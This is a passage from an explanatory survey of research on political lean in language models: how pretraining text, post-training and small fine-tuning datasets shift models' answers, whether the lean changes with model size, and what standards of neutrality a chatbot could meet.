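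On average, 42% of the base models' replies contained no usable answer, compared with 11% of the assistants'. Rozado had GPT-3.5 match each reply to one of the listed answers and checked a sample himself. He and GPT-3.5 agreed on 93% of the assistants' replies but only 56% of the base models'. He therefore calls the base-model results inconclusive. The lean could already have been in the training text, and it might have become visible only when post-training, even if politically neutral, taught the models to answer questions.

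Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, avoided unusable replies by reading the probabilities of the listed answers. They compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 Pew survey questions. For a question with N answers in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", they calculated

match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and averaged this over all questions. W is how far the model's probabilities have to move along the scale, on average, to reproduce the group's answers. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first two of four answers, and the model always picks the first. Half of the probability then has to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the match is 0.83.

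The table shows the results for two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, a later model with post-training.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model matched liberals and conservatives equally well, while the later model was closer to liberals. But the later model matched every group, including liberals, less well than the base model did. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas people who share an ideology still disagree with each other. Two models from AI21 Labs showed a smaller shift: the base model was 0.014 closer to conservatives than to liberals, and the post-trained one was 0.008 closer to liberals.

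OpenAI's post-trained models best matched groups that were liberal, well educated and well paid. These groups resemble the workers who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model. Those workers were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or older, and people of that age were among those the models matched worst. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding too much from this, because OpenAI has not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

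Later work suggests that base models do show a political lean when they can write freely. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) asked models for policy recommendations for the United States. It found that base models' recommendations leaned left too, though generally less than assistants' did.

*The Neutral Mask* compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". A model whose completions lean left on one topic and right on another could easily average out near the centre. The post-trained version gave neutral summaries for both prompts.

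The same paper reports the model's internal activity along a direction that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democratic members. Post-training shrank the range of scores along this direction on 84 prompts from about 1.75 to 0.40, but the direction was still there. According to the paper, post-training disconnects partisan knowledge from the output without removing it. However, the direction came from the post-trained model, so the base model's scores along it are hard to interpret politically.

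### The training text

Companies rarely publish their training data, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three models with open data (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They took large samples of English documents, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

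| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Raw text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Raw text | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Raw text | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

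Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by far the widest margin being in the post-training data. The models that labelled the documents may be politically biased themselves, but a comparison with human labels showed that they missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true gap may be larger. A separate count of news articles also found more from publishers known to lean left than from those known to lean right.

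Ceron and colleagues then measured the documents' stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and compared it with the models' answers. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation with its main dataset was already 0.92 in the base model and rose only to 0.96 after training on example answers.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The raw-text datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model would match another model's training data almost as well as its own. The researchers also stress that their results don't show that changing the data would change the models.

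Showing that requires changing the training text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, on news articles and Reddit posts from the left, the centre and the right, then repeated the PCT. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so the researchers had it fill in the missing word in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

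Left-wing text generally moved the scores left and right-wing text moved them right. After left-wing Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to -3.03. The average shift in its social score was much smaller, at 1.6 points for Reddit posts and 0.6 for news articles. Adding more partisan text or training on it for longer didn't push the model to the extremes, which suggests that a lean from the original training is hard to overwrite this way.

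A lean picked up from the added training text can also carry over to a task that doesn't ask for political opinions. Feng and colleagues trained their versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. For hate speech against Black people, the left-wing Reddit version scored 89.8 and the right-wing one 88.0. For hate speech against white people, the left-wing version scored 85.1 and the right-wing one 86.9. The differences are small, and the pattern has exceptions, since the right-wing Reddit version was the worst at detecting hatred of men.

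### A few hundred examples

Post-training uses much less text, but even a small amount can change a model's political lean. Rozado made left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 by training each on just over 30,000 pieces of text, including magazine articles, book extracts and generated answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* used far fewer examples, and none that mentioned a party or politician.

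The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, with answers that favoured free markets in one version, favoured the left in another, and were meant to be balanced in a third. All these answers were written in dry academic prose. Another dataset had 100 questions about music, with answers that favoured either country music or pop, indie and hip-hop. All the datasets passed OpenAI's automatic checks for harmful training data.

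The models then answered questions on other subjects. In all ten subject areas, including criminal justice, health and education, training on free-market economics moved the answers to the right and training on left-wing economics moved them to the left. Answers about things like jigsaw puzzles barely changed. The researchers also gave the models the PCT and the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat as a check using questions written by people.

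| Training data | PCT economic | PCT social | Closest German party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | -8.4 | -8.1 | Greens (86%) |
| Left-wing economics | -10.0 | -9.5 | The Left (93%) |
| Balanced economics | -3.5 | -5.7 | Greens (78%) |
| Right-wing economics | -4.0 | -6.6 | Greens (75%) |
| Right-wing economics, chatbot style | +1.4 | -6.0 | Free Democrats (77%) |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | -9.6 | -8.8 | The Left (92%) |
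| Country music | +3.4 | +6.1 | AfD (89%) |

A hundred answers in praise of country music moved GPT-4.1 from the libertarian left to the authoritarian right, and from the Greens to the far-right AfD. The researchers suspect that the model infers what kind of person would give those answers in the training data, then answers everything else as that person would. They haven't confirmed this, but it fits the idea that post-training builds the assistant's character from people in the training text.

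On the PCT, training on balanced economics answers moved the economic score to the right by about as much as training on free-market answers did, so the political slant of the answers can't explain the whole shift. The researchers think the "balanced" answers may have been to the right of GPT-4.1's usual ones. The score may also have moved for reasons unrelated to politics, as it did when Kamal and colleagues trained models on film reviews and maths problems. The two versions differed more clearly in their free-text answers on other subjects. On a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), these moved to the right by 0.20 after training on free-market economics and by 0.05 after training on balanced economics.

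Other checks support the main finding. Judge models from three companies agreed on the direction of nearly all the shifts, and a smaller effect also appeared in Gemma 3 12B. But when the order of the options was reversed in a separate forced-choice test, the model trained on free-market economics changed its usual answer to 40% of the questions. For the PCT and the German quiz, the researchers averaged the results over both orders.

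Putting five of the training examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, shifted answers about economics almost as much as fine-tuning did. But the free-market examples in the prompt had little effect on other subjects, so the change across subjects depended on fine-tuning.

Companies don't normally train an assistant on 200 economics answers alone. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples, on topics such as programming and productivity, the left-wing version kept about half its shift and the right-wing version lost most of it. A few hundred slanted examples among hundreds of thousands would presumably matter much less. But the slant in OLMo 3's post-training data is spread across the whole collection, so the ordinary examples have already diluted it as much as they will.

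### What developers choose

A company can influence its model by selecting the training examples, telling raters what to reward, or writing standing instructions for the finished chatbot. Outsiders can rarely see any of these, but they can check whether a model's answers favour its maker's side.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with countries instead of parties. They gave seven models from American, French and Chinese companies descriptions of incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They tested the models before and after post-training.

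The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China. After post-training, the odds that it would side with China were about 18 to 1. Post-training also moved three Western models against China and two of the other three Chinese models towards it. So six of the seven models shifted in the direction their country of origin would suggest, but that is too few to rule out chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't bring out. But since the same questions revealed a strong preference in the post-trained Qwen, the Chinese text it was trained on can't easily explain the result by itself.

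This shows that post-training can create a preference, but not that companies intended a left-wing one. If the lean were deliberate, competing companies would all have had to make the same choice, including xAI, whose leaders said they wanted the opposite. Rozado thinks the lean could be an unintended effect of the instructions given to raters or of prevailing cultural norms. He also suggests that other companies may have trained their models on ChatGPT's answers and so copied its lean, though he doubts that this explains every model.

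Standing instructions can change a model's politics, as the experiments with political roles showed, but they are an unlikely cause of most published scores. Many researchers test models through the developer interface, which normally leaves out the instructions that a company gives its own chat app.

### Training for truth

A left lean might also be a side effect of accuracy. If the facts on climate change, for example, fit the left's position better, a model that learns to prefer true statements will agree with the left more often.

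Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested for political lean in reward models, which score answers in place of human raters during post-training. They began with three existing models trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones.

The team then trained new reward models solely to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: facts from Wikipedia (FEVER), science questions (SciQ), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini generated. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset and repeated each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data.

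The test for political lean had the models score 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score. The gap usually grew with model size, from 160 million to 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The three existing reward models showed the same pattern, but they also differed in their training data, so size may not be the reason.

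The lean appeared even though Fulay and colleagues had removed the political content they found in the truth datasets before training, which might otherwise have explained it. They searched for this content with keywords and checked the matches by hand, finding it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. SciQ, for instance, had 35 examples on the environment, including a question whose correct answer blamed recent global warming on human actions.

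False statements and right-leaning ones might also share a style, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, the team trained a simple program that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the generated facts, so style may explain the result there. It did not show a similar lean on the other three datasets, though subtler features of style could still matter.

The political statements are a weaker point because GPT-3.5 wrote all of them. In one pair, the left-leaning statement supports equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning one adds that such rights "undermine traditional values". A model that has learned to mark down doubtful claims might prefer the left-leaning statement because it states a principle, without a disputed claim about consequences. The researchers read samples of the pairs and found no inappropriate positions, but they couldn't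 rule out a systematic difference in style.

The results by topic also don't fit the explanation that the lean comes mainly from agreement between science and the left. If it did, climate change should show one of the strongest left leans. Combining the paper's coefficients for the truth-trained models gives a left lean of only 0.07 points on climate change, compared with 0.23 on labour unions, where the scientific evidence is much less clear. On the death penalty, the models favoured the right by 0.15 points.

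The lean may also come from the original training text. Pythia was trained on The Pile, in which Ceron and colleagues found more than two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The base models may already have associated left-leaning statements with reliable writing, and the truth training may have brought out this association. Repeating the experiment with base models trained mostly on right-leaning text would help settle the question, but Fulay and colleagues did not do this and leave the cause open.

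A lean can also make a model less accurate. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) found that models tended to answer economic questions more accurately when the truth favoured government intervention than when it favoured markets. Two Qwen 3 base models already showed this difference, while the newest models tested tended to be more accurate when the truth favoured markets. Better training for truth should reduce such errors, though it may preserve a lean on questions where the facts favour one side.

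### What more text would change

The evidence points to more than one source. The pretraining text contains more left-leaning than right-leaning writing, and some base models lean slightly left when they write freely. Post-training then seems to turn the base model's mixture of voices into one assistant that answers much more consistently, and post-training data can be even more one-sided than the pretraining text.

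Training on more text would not necessarily reduce a lean from any of these sources. If the lean comes from the proportions of left-wing and right-wing writing, there is no reason to expect ten times as much text in the same proportions to remove it. If it comes from facts that favour one side, a better-informed model should keep it. If it comes from example answers and ratings, it need not shrink when developers add more raw text, because the new base model will go through the same post-training.

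## Does the bias shrink as models get larger?

Larger models usually score further left than smaller ones on political tests, so there is little sign that the bias shrinks. But small models often answer almost at random, which puts them near the centre of the chart. A larger model may therefore look more left-wing partly because its answers depend more on the content of the questions. Larger models also tend to answer more consistently, though not completely so, and they keep some of the answering habits that distort scores.

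### Further left with more parameters

Exler and colleagues gave the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat to seven open models in German and English. They turned each model's match with five parties in the German parliament into a share of imaginary seats, then averaged the parties' positions:

θ = Σ (position × seats) / Σ seats

The positions follow the seating order in the chamber: -1 for The Left, -0.5 for the Social Democrats, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the Christian Democrats and 1 for the AfD. A model that agrees equally with all five scores zero. One that agrees 80%, 70%, 75%, 40% and 25% with them, in that order, scores -0.24, or 24% to the left, so a percentage that looks small can reflect a clear preference.

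| Parameters | Models | Average lean to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion | 3 | 9% |
| 32 billion | 2 | 14% |
| 70 billion | 2 | 22% |

Seven models is a small sample, but the order is unlikely to be a coincidence. Ranking the models by their lean also sorted them by size. If size made no difference, seven independent scores would fall into the three size groups in the right order about once in 210 tries. The smallest and largest models were 13 points apart, while switching language moved a model's score by only 3.5 points on average. An earlier study, co-written by team member Luca Rettenberger, also linked larger size to a stronger lean, using the quiz for a different election. Gurgurov and colleagues reported the same link on the Political Compass Test.

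The bigger problem is that the seven scores aren't independent and the groups differ in more than size. Four of the models, including the two largest, are Meta's Llamas. The two 32-billion-parameter models come from other developers, who trained them to reason at length before answering. The cleanest comparisons are between the small and large versions of Llama 2 and of Llama 3, but two pairs from one company can't establish a general rule.

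The scale also puts the Social Democrats to the left of the Greens because of where they sit in the chamber, so a model that moved from the Social Democrats towards the Greens would seem to move right. More importantly, a model that answered at random, or answered "neutral" to everything, would match all the parties about equally well and score close to zero. One of the 32-billion-parameter models, Simplescaling S1, gave 21 neutral answers out of 38 in German and none in English.

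A larger study found no clear effect of size. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, asked 43 models American survey questions on divisive subjects such as abortion, immigration and the presidential election. They asked each question ten times and sorted the answers into Democratic, Republican and neutral. Their score multiplies the direction of the answers by their consistency:

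direction = (Democratic answers − Republican answers) / all answers

score = direction × (1 − entropy / log₂ 3)

Entropy measures how mixed the answers are. It is zero if they all fall into one category and log₂ 3, about 1.58, if they split evenly among the three. For example, a model that gives 80% Democratic, 10% Republican and 10% neutral answers has a direction of 0.7 and a score of 0.29. A model that gives 95% Democratic and 5% Republican answers has a direction of 0.9 and a score of 0.74. Most of the difference between the two scores comes from consistency.

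The scores ranged from -0.39 to 1.00 and averaged 0.23, slightly on the Democratic side. If larger models were more consistent and leaned the same way, they should have scored higher. Peng and colleagues found no significant link between size and score, which counts against a strong effect of size.

But the researchers' test could easily have missed a moderate link between size and bias. Companies don't publish parameter counts for most commercial models, so the researchers could include only open models, 30 at most, and just five of those had more than 64 billion parameters. They also grouped the scores into three categories before testing: below 0, from 0 to 0.4, and above 0.4. A model whose score rose from 0.05 to 0.35 as it grew would have stayed in the same category.

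Individual scores suggest that the developer may matter more than size. The two models furthest towards the Republican side were both from Google's Gemma 2 family. The one with 9 billion parameters scored -0.37, and the one with 27 billion scored -0.39.

### Small models look neutral because they guess

Debevc and colleagues found a stronger lean in larger models on the Political Compass Test (PCT), but they doubt that it reflects a stronger political commitment. For each statement, they took the model's most probable answer and recorded which way it moved the score. Two of the four options move the score left and two move it right, so a model that guesses will choose an answer that moves it left half the time.

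The table shows how often the answers leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions. The "role" columns show the results when the prompt told the model to be a left-wing libertarian.

| Model | Economic, no role | Economic, role | Social, no role | Social, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% | 57% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 78% | 65% | 89% |
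| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 84% | 70% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55% | 56% | 55% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% | 74% | 64% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67% | 79% | 69% | 89% |

When the models were given no role, the share of left-wing economic answers rose from 50% to 71% in Gemma 3 and from 55% to 67% in Qwen 3. There are only 18 economic statements, so Gemma went from 9 left-wing answers to about 13, and Qwen from about 10 to 12. The social figures rose by similar amounts. A habit of agreeing can't explain the social rise, because the researchers gave equal weight to the statements where agreeing is libertarian and those where it is authoritarian.

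Gemma 3 1B looks moderate on the PCT chart because its strong answers pointed left as often as right and cancelled out. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79% of the economic statements, more often than any of the other seven models. When Meyer and colleagues gave the same model a 300-item personality inventory, it answered every item with the same number.

A simple calculation shows how guessing can hide a lean. Suppose a model answers a share a of the statements according to their content and guesses on the rest. If L is the share of left-wing answers among those it doesn't guess, then

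share pointing left = 0.5 + a × (L − 0.5)

If a model with an L of 0.75 guesses on every statement, 50% of its answers point left. If it answers 84% of the statements according to their content and guesses on the rest, 71% point left. The lean looks much stronger, although L hasn't changed.

The figures without a role can't show whether a or L is growing. The role columns allow a rough check, because guessing pulls those answers towards 50% too. If a model guesses equally often with and without the role, dividing its normal lean by its lean in the role (both measured from 50%) removes the effect of guessing. On social questions, this ratio is between 38% and 54% for every model above 1 billion parameters, with no steady trend by size. On economics, the ratio falls from 86% for Gemma 3 4B to 62% for Gemma 3 27B, and from 83% to 59% between the smallest and largest Qwen models.

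By this measure, the larger models don't lean further left relative to what they can express. The check is only approximate, because the smallest models' figures are so close to 50% that rounding affects the result. Larger models may also be better at playing a role, which could hide some growth in their normal lean.

Debevc and colleagues conclude that a model that scores far from the centre must be responding to the content of the statements, but that this doesn't make it more ideologically committed than a small model. They tested only four sizes in each family and don't claim a general scaling law. Random answers would also give a small model a score near zero on the Wahl-O-Mat, so their explanation could account for some of the pattern there.

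Someone who switches from Gemma 3 4B to Gemma 3 27B will get more left-wing answers to these questions, whether the larger model has a stronger lean or just guesses less. But the smaller model's score is no reason to think it would treat political subjects more fairly.

### More consistent, up to a point

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of consistency. The researchers gave personality questionnaires to about two dozen open models, from 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. The questionnaires included the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In the main test, each model answered the questions 250 times in different random orders, at temperature zero, and could see its earlier answers.

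Larger models varied less in their answers to the same question. But even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

The researchers call this substantial instability and suggest that models may "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a standard deviation of 0.3, which is what a model would have if it answered 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other. A Big Five score also averages about nine questions, which cancels some of the variation. The researchers didn't test people with the same 250 orders, so there is no human figure for comparison. But 0.3 is an average over many questions, and the answers to some may change far more.

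Some of the improvement with size may also come from the limits of the rating scale. The larger models described themselves in more flattering terms, with higher scores on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower scores on neuroticism and the three harmful traits. Many scores were outside the usual human range. Answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary. On a 1-to-5 scale, the standard deviation can be as high as 2 if the average answer is 3, but no higher than 0.87 if the average is 4.8. Tosato and colleagues point out this ceiling effect themselves.

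The flattering scores also show which way the answers lean. Larger models scored further from the midpoint on these questionnaires, as they did on political ones. Guessing could again explain part of the pattern if smaller models guess more, since random answers average 3, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5.

How much size helps consistency depends on what changes between runs. When models could see their earlier answers, the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters became much less consistent, while the four larger ones became more consistent. Rewording the questions caused more variation than reordering them in the four large models, but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. So the gap in consistency between small and large models might be wider in a long conversation than when each question starts a new chat.

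The researchers also rewrote the items to suit chatbots, for instance by replacing "is depressed, blue" with "focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so asking about human experiences can't be the main cause of the variation.

#### Reasoning before answering

Tosato and colleagues found that models were mostly less consistent when they reasoned before answering. The answers of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models varied more when the models put more effort into reasoning, and those of Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning than without it. Most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen models also became more confident in each answer. The researchers think that a model produces different justifications in different runs, and these lead it to different answers.

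Debevc and colleagues found that reasoning made the Qwen 3 models' political scores steadier. This may not conflict with Tosato and colleagues' result, which concerns single answers rather than a total over many statements. Individual answers can change more often while the total changes less, if the changes go in different directions. Tosato and colleagues also used the same temperature with and without reasoning, while Debevc and colleagues used the settings recommended for each mode. We therefore can't safely assume that a reasoning model will be more consistent, or less, on a new test.

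Consistency doesn't improve steadily with size in every family either. Debevc and colleagues had their eight models judge hate speech and measured how much the estimated probability of a "hate" verdict varied across texts and prompts. In Gemma 3, the standard deviation fell from 0.43 in the smallest model to 0.23 in the largest. In Qwen 3, it was 0.37, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.38, from smallest to largest. Most of Gemma's improvement came from more confident verdicts on individual texts, not from less sensitivity to the prompt.

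#### Do the answers fit together?

A model can answer each question the same way every time and still contradict itself across related questions. Mazeika and others argued in 2025 that larger and more capable models have more coherent values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested 16 models by varying statements in steps and checking whether each model's preference kept moving in one direction. It found no link between coherence and model size.

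On average, preferences only rose or only fell in 58% of the comparisons. The best result among the GPT-5.4 models was 74%, from the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning switched on. Mistral and Llama models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters did about as well as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Most of the reversals were probably small, because a curve that only rises or only falls still fitted the answers well, with an average R² of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect fit).

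Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, looked at political questions that don't neatly divide left from right. Earlier research had found that larger models have more identifiable views, but it wasn't clear whether this held for other kinds of question. Nikolaev chose issues on which reasonable people in the same political camp disagree and democracies have different policies. For instance, Germany has closed its nuclear power stations while France still runs them, and New Zealand permits and regulates sex work while Sweden punishes buyers.

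Each question has a five-point scale that runs from support for one policy to support for the other, so a model can't endorse both in a single answer. Both large and small models were often incoherent. They rarely gave a neutral answer, and when they took clear positions, they largely agreed with each other.

One possible explanation is that ordinary political quizzes are easier to answer consistently. Training text contains many writers who support both higher taxes and abortion rights, and a model that has learned this pattern can use it to answer dozens of PCT statements. That pattern would help much less with questions about nuclear power. If so, a large model's consistent PCT score may show only that it has learned which left-wing opinions go together, not that it has settled views on policy in general.

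### Answering habits

Size does little to remove response bias. Meyer and colleagues compared response bias with the number of parameters in 46 open models, from 1 to 70 billion. The correlations were between -0.14 and -0.25 for the five personality traits, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, so bias may still decline slightly as models grow. But even a correlation of -0.25 means that size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in bias among the models.

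Very small models seem more likely to fail completely. Of the five models that gave the same number for all 300 items, four had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The fifth, TildeOpen, had 30 billion.

Ten proprietary models had less response bias than the open ones, although the difference was significant for only two traits. The proprietary models had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. They are probably larger than most of the open models, but their post-training also differed, so the result can't show that size reduced the bias.

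Response bias can also distort a comparison between a small model and a large one. A small model that agrees with almost everything will look authoritarian on the PCT, and a larger version that doesn't do this will seem more libertarian even if its answers reflect no new opinion. The shares that Debevc and colleagues calculated for single statements avoid this problem, unlike ordinary PCT scores.

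### Parameters, text and post-training

Few of these comparisons change only the number of parameters. Larger models often train on more text, newer models often train on more recent text, and developers may use different example answers in post-training. Any of these differences could change a model's political bias.

Training on more recent text might move a model further from the political centre. Feng and colleagues continued training two small models on text from before and after Donald Trump's rise in politics, and the later text left them further from the centre of the political compass. Exler and colleagues found that Llama 3 models leaned about 3 points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size. Newer training text could have contributed, but so could any other change Meta made between the two versions.

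Post-training could matter more than any of this. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values during this stage and found that they came mostly from the example answers the models were trained to imitate. Later training on people's preferences usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected replies in common datasets express similar values. When the researchers made datasets in which those values differed more, this training could override what the model had learned from the examples. Two models could therefore end up with similar values despite very different sizes if they learned from the same example answers, or with very different values despite being the same size if they didn't.

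The leading commercial models fit this explanation. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 was far more one-sided than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their makers don't publish the models' sizes, but both are presumably very large, so size is unlikely to explain the gap.

In distillation, developers train a small model on a larger model's output, and the small model may copy the larger one's values or consistency. *Incoherent Values?* notes that this makes the effect of size hard to investigate. The two models could look much alike even if they would have differed with separate training.

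Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to recognise true statements, and the models' left lean usually grew with size. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of parameters, because the Pythia models they started from had all learned from the same collection of text. But reward models score statements instead of answering users. A larger one might also score left-leaning and right-leaning statements more differently because it is better at telling them apart.

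#### Following one model through training

Researchers can isolate the effect of the amount of training text by following a single model through training, because the model is trained on more text while its number of parameters stays the same. Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, did this for social stereotypes, using more than 780 checkpoints, mainly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so a model with no preference scores 50%.

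The stereotypes appeared very early in training, at about the same time as basic language ability. In the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, the scores rose most steeply within the first 7% of training on raw text. They then stayed roughly level, although the model went on to train on more than ten times as much text. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters followed a similar pattern, and post-training changed the scores only slightly.

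This resembles the results for small models on political tests. A model that has learned almost nothing looks unbiased because it has no stereotypes to express. Once it has learned which words usually go together, training on more text of the same kind doesn't correct those associations. Yahia and colleagues found that the models' preferences matched the word associations in their training text early on and continued to do so.

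They also compared 25 models with the same number of parameters but different mixtures of training text. The mixture had irregular effects on scores. On one benchmark, two models trained on separate collections of text scored 61.0% and 61.9%, while a model trained on a mixture of both collections scored 63.5%. On another benchmark, filtering for higher-quality documents raised the score for one collection and lowered it for the other.

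Chance also affected some stereotype scores. Ten versions of one Pythia model differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their overall scores were similar, but their scores on stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 percentage points. If political answers vary in the same way, comparing one small model with one large one could be misleading on a single issue, even if it is sound overall.

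Political views may take longer to develop than stereotypes, because a model needs more than word associations to judge a policy. Some character traits do seem to emerge late in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took snapshots of OLMo 3 7B at different points in its training, found directions in its internal activity that correspond to character traits, and applied them to a later version trained on example answers. For one trait, the direction had a reliable effect only if it was taken after the model had trained on about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly half of its eventual total. But the trait may have existed earlier in a form that didn't transfer to the later version.

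No one seems to have run an equivalent study of political answers or tested how data volume alone affects political lean. Feng and colleagues came closest when they trained small models on increasing amounts of partisan text and found that this didn't push the models to the extremes. But they added slanted text to finished models, whereas developers building a larger model usually collect more text of every kind.

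Existing datasets give only weak evidence about how more text would affect bias. Of the three raw-text collections that Ceron and colleagues studied, the largest, Dolma 3, is about nine times the size of the smallest, The Pile. Dolma 3 was also the least lopsided, though it still leaned left. But the collections come from different sources and were filtered differently, so the difference may have nothing to do with size.

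## When is a lean unfair, and can it be reduced?

Making a model larger or training it on more text doesn't reliably remove a political lean, so anyone who wants to reduce it has to do so deliberately. They have to decide what a fair chatbot would do, and people who complain about bias often disagree about that.

### Rival standards

The centre of a political test is a poor standard for judging whether a lean is unfair, though it is the easiest to apply. The test's makers decide where the centre is, and a model can score there by answering at random.

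Comparing the model with the average voter at least ties the score to real people. But voters differ between countries, and majorities can be wrong. A chatbot that matched the average American voter of the 1950s would have disapproved of marriage between Black and white people.

Another standard compares a model's responses to mirrored requests, and ignores its opinions. If one user wants an essay for stricter gun laws and another wants one against them, both should get equally good help. This suits the way people use chatbots. It also detects unfairness most people would recognise, such as when models supported identical motions less once Chen and colleagues attached a right-wing party's name. It is less useful for open questions such as "Should we have stricter gun laws?", which have no mirror image.

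On political questions, a chatbot could present arguments from both sides, decline to take a side, or follow the evidence regardless of which party it favors. Evidence can't settle every question, though. Economists can estimate how many jobs would be lost if the minimum wage rose, but not how many lost jobs are acceptable in exchange for better pay.

Two of these standards, treating requests equally and following the evidence, can conflict. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that a carbon tax would slow global warming, and another asks for an essay arguing that the tax is pointless because human emissions don't warm the planet. If the chatbot treats the requests equally, it writes a confident, well-argued essay for each user, but the second relies on a false claim. If it follows the evidence, it helps the first user and corrects the second. The conflict disappears if the second user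 instead wants to argue that the tax would be hard on poor households, because a chatbot can make that case well without false claims.

### Neutral to a degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no chatbot can be completely neutral. A moderate position between left and right is itself a political position, and silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral reflects values such as tolerance, which not everybody shares. In practice, training text and human raters also have biases, and because answers vary at random, a model that is balanced on average can still give a user a one-sided answer.

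These arguments show that every way of answering involves a choice, but not that all the choices are equally biased. Fisher and colleagues don't think they are. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to get closer to it.

| Approximation | What it means | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user gets no help |
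| Avoidance | It gives related facts but no direct answer | A bare fact can sound like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and weak views can look strong |
| Output transparency | It may take a side but labels the answer as slanted | The slant can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives everybody the same answer | It can't adapt to the user |
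| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's politics | It may reinforce what users already think |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose between models with different leanings | Models contradict each other, and some may be unsafe |

Some of these exclude each other. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as

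M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

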